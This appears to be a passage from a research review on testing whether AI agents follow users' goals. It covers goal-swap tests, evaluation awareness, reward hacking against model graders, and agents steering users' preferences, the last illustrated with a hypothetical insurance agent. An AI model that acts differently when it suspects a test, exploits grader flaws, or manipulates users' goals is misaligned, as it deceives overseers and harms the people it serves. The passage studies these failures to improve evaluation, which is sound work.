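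The goal-swap test requires knowing which way a goal should shift a choice, but not which choice is right in a given case. This is an advantage because experts often disagree about the right choice. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, rheumatologists showed low agreement with an AI system's treatment recommendations and with one another's ratings of them. Experts seem to agree more easily on direction. When Chandak and colleagues had physicians label whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect values such as the patient's autonomy, pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time. But 83% of the disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all, and the other 17% were about whether the option promoted or violated it.

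### Experiments that vary stated goals

*Right vs. Right* (2024) used an early version of this test. It measured how often a language model facing a moral dilemma changed its choice when the prompt favoured the opposite value.

The closest example in medicine is Basu's study, in which models always acknowledged the patient's values but changed their recommendations only modestly. How often recommendations moved in the right direction matters more than the size of the change, because a model that recommended more aggressive care to a patient who wanted caution would also show a large change.

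Basu also tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on one case. The two that helped most were having the model score each treatment on several criteria and having it disclose its default leanings. Only eight of the patient's statements implied a direction, and each of these two changes raised the number for which the recommendation moved the right way from four to five (50% to 62.5%). Having a second model review the recommendation for ethical problems changed nothing.

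Narayan and colleagues' study includes something close to a goal swap. In one version the patient added that they were anxious about being treated, and in another that they were anxious about leaving the aneurysm alone. If the second fear is a reason to treat, the published counts give these shifts:

| Model | Recommended treatment, patient fears treatment | Recommended treatment, patient fears no treatment | Shift |
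|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 of 67 | 20 of 67 | −6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 67 | 19 of 67 | 6 points |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 29 of 67 | 32 of 67 | 4 points |

These shifts are tiny, and switching from the clinician's voice to the patient's affected Gemini more (16 points) than changing what the patient feared. A fear is also not quite a goal, since a good adviser might answer a fear of rupture by explaining that the risk is low, without changing the recommendation. Claude did not commit to a recommendation for 13 of the patients who feared treatment, which may be sensible for an adviser but is no use from an agent that has to choose. Narayan and colleagues class moves away from the specialists' decision as harmful, and after they added a fear there were 18 of these, against 10 moves towards the decision. However, the specialists had not heard the added fears, so some of the 18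 moves might have been right for a patient who really had that fear.

Shopping agents react far more strongly to stated preferences. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents compare two products in an online shop and put one in the basket. For six models, they added a sentence about the user, such as that she was on a tight budget or would pay more for a better product. The stated preference then dominated the choice, and little else affected it.

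These agents would do very well on the goal-swap test, but a user with a tight budget may still want to pay a dollar more for something much better. In a stricter test, researchers would change the rating of one goal in small steps. If the woman choosing insurance raises "keep my monthly cost low" from 5 to 6, and her other ratings stay at 9 and 10, the agent should still choose a plan that keeps her specialist. Researchers could find the rating at which the agent switches plans and ask her whether she would switch at that rating too.

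### What the goal-swap test misses

An agent may react to wording rather than meaning. If the word "budget" makes it search for the lowest price, it will pass a test that swaps in a goal containing that word, but fail when the user writes that money has been short since the divorce. Researchers should therefore express each goal in several ways, and also make changes that should have no effect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a good way to make such changes, which is to shuffle the positions of eight products and attach labels such as "Sponsored" at random. Irrelevant changes can greatly affect an agent's choices. When Cherep and colleagues matched products on price and rating, a line of promotional text or an incentive such as free shipping raised GPT-4o's chance of choosing a product by an average of 62 percentage points.

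A principal also wants more from an agent than following goals. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) says that whether an agent should buy something depends on how good its grounds are, the price, the urgency, and whether the user can undo the purchase. The models tested often bought when people would have wanted them to ask first. An agent could have a shift of 100 and still commit the woman to a year's contract when she only wanted to hear about it.

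A harder problem is that the agent may recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) finds that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Even the four open-source models it examined scored 0.78 to 0.81 on a measure equivalent to the c-statistic. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. An agent could follow the goals it was given when a prompt looks like a test and favour the plan with the higher commission otherwise.

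It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) had models control robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. However, the tasks that prompted these mentions may have differed from the rest, and in one episode the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test but the model still carried out the dangerous instruction.

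*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring the gap directly, by comparing a model's behaviour on the same task when it recognises a test and when the task looks like ordinary use. For goal swaps, researchers could copy real requests with the users' permission, change the goals in the copy, and stop the agent just before it buys. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a model may recognise some high-stakes tasks as tests because nobody yet uses models for them. Insurance is a fairly easy case because choosing a health plan is an ordinary request.

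### From measurement to reward

Hospitals can use a DQI for audits or to prepare for a visit, but an AI developer might want to use a similar score as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires a much more accurate score than an audit does, because random errors largely cancel out in an audit. In training, each decision gets its own reward, and if the grader regularly makes the same mistake, the model will tend to learn to produce whatever triggers it.

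The regression score would be a particularly bad reward. In the earlier example of 100 patients who each have a 0.60 predicted probability of surgery, an agent would earn the full reward by recommending surgery to all of them, and would lose the reward for each patient whose good reasons to refuse it accepted. If developers later refitted the equation to the agent's own decisions, the score would reward the agent for whatever it already tended to recommend.

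There is good evidence that models exploit rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with one language model as the grader, and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger models. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, which might have seemed good enough for an audit.

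A stronger grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, did much better. For medicine, the panel consistently rejected between 15% and 21% of the new credits, and this share did not rise. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answer never made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. In the insurance example, a grader might credit an agent for checking "the deductibles and whether the specialist accepts the plan" when it had only checked the deductibles.

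Better grading doesn't help if the rubric leaves things out. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model on 86% of prompts. When it judged the answers without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including things, and only about 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving things out. The panel consists of models, which may miss the same errors as the graders, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. Still, an agent rewarded for mentioning the deductible, the specialist and dental cover could easily learn to mention every consideration without weighing any of them.

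*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) made the problem easier to observe by adding a known flaw to the grader, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight setups. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before this training, 47.4 after training without the flaw, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The researchers chose the flaws and made the bonus large, so the experiment can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that training can make a model worse while its reward keeps rising. Models also tended to find a flaw sooner if the behaviour it rewarded often appeared in good answers. That is a worry for concordance, because good advisers tell people that they have considered their goals, and an agent could learn to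 say this without considering the person's goals.

Two remedies look promising, although neither can supply a goal that nobody recorded. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model never has a fixed target, much as an auditor might change the knowledge questions each year. It reports that removing 30% to 50% of the criteria works best. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training starts.

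### How far to trust a model grader

Model graders can be accurate when the criteria are specific. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three experienced financial analysts checked 4,052 items in financial reports. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed 90% of the time, and a model agreed with an analyst slightly more often (85%) than two analysts agreed with each other (81%). A panel of models is probably good enough to check whether an agent found a deductible.

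But agreement between graders, or between a grader's first and second attempt, does not show that the scores are right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made model graders agree more with one another but not more with people. Developers therefore need some human ratings, including from the people whose goals are at stake. They also need to collect new ones during training, because a grader that agreed with people at the start may not agree with them about the answers a model has since learned to give.

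### Steering the goals towards the choice

Even a perfect grader would fail if the agent could influence the goals it is graded against. Suppose an agent earns a reward when the plan it picks matches the goals it has collected, and it has learned that Plan A is quick to find and easy to justify. It asks the woman with asthma, "Would you like to avoid paying for cover you may never use?" She agrees. It mentions what other people her age pay, then immediately asks how important a low monthly cost is, and she says 9. It never asks about her doctors. It records a low monthly cost as her only goal and enrols her in Plan A. The grader scores this as a perfect match, but Plan A would not let her keep her specialist, which she would have rated most important before the agent's questions.

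This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive her, because training would favour ways of asking that produce goals that are easier to satisfy.

A goal-swap test might miss this if the researchers only give the agent a different written list of goals. The agent may follow the new list faithfully, because the fault lies in how it makes the list. The researchers should instead change what a simulated user wants, let the agent interview her, and check which plan it picks. An agent that steers everyone towards Plan A would then have a shift near 0.

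People's stated preferences change with how they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question shifted people's answers towards whichever theory of preference the researchers had chosen. The researchers did this to make the answers more useful for training, but a seller could use the same method. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose books with the help of a chat agent, and one book in five was sponsored. When the agent only listed sponsored books first, people chose them 27% of the time, not clearly more than with an ordinary search page. When it actively promoted them, people chose them 55.5% of the time, even though the books were labelled "Sponsored" and the researchers had warned that some products would be promoted.

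*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a slower form of this, called "preference laundering", in which a system shifts what its user wants towards its own objectives over many conversations and then appears to serve her wishes. These sources show that steering is possible and that it works on people. None of them tests whether an agent trained on a concordance reward would start steering by itself, which would be a valuable experiment.

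### Having someone else record the goals first

The obvious remedy is to have a separate party record the woman's goals before the agent speaks to her. The agent can read this record but not change it, and the grader uses it. The trial by Stacey and colleagues, in which surgeons received a report of their patients' preferences, is a medical precedent. The remedy removes the agent's easiest way to improve its score, and developers who use concordance as a reward should treat it as a minimum.

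The person recording the goals can influence the answers too. An insurer's form might ask five questions about price and none about doctors, and even a neutral recorder's wording can affect what people say. Recorders should have no stake in the decision, and should test different wordings on similar groups of people to see how much the answers change.

The other difficulty is that people may not know their goals at the start. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) argues that an agent with no preferences of its own can still serve people badly because they can't fully put theirs into words. *Beyond expert users* goes further, arguing that agents should help people construct their preferences. If the woman assumes that every plan covers her specialist, she may not list keeping him as a goal until the agent tells her that Plan A doesn't. Scoring the agent against a record of her goals fixed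 before that conversation would penalise it for telling her something she needed to know.

It would be better for the separate party to record the user's goals twice, once before the agent speaks to her and again after it has explained the options but before it recommends one. The separate party should also ask her what changed her mind, and grade the agent against the second record. The agent could still steer her during the explanation. This is hard to detect in one person, because learning and steering both change her ratings, but it is easier to detect in a group. Researchers could randomly assign some users to the agent and others to a balanced decision aid, then have the separate party record everyone's goals. If the agent's users come away caring much more about monthly cost, and the agent then puts most of them in the cheapest plan, it has probably been steering them. The decision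 aid can also be slanted, which would make the comparison less reliable.
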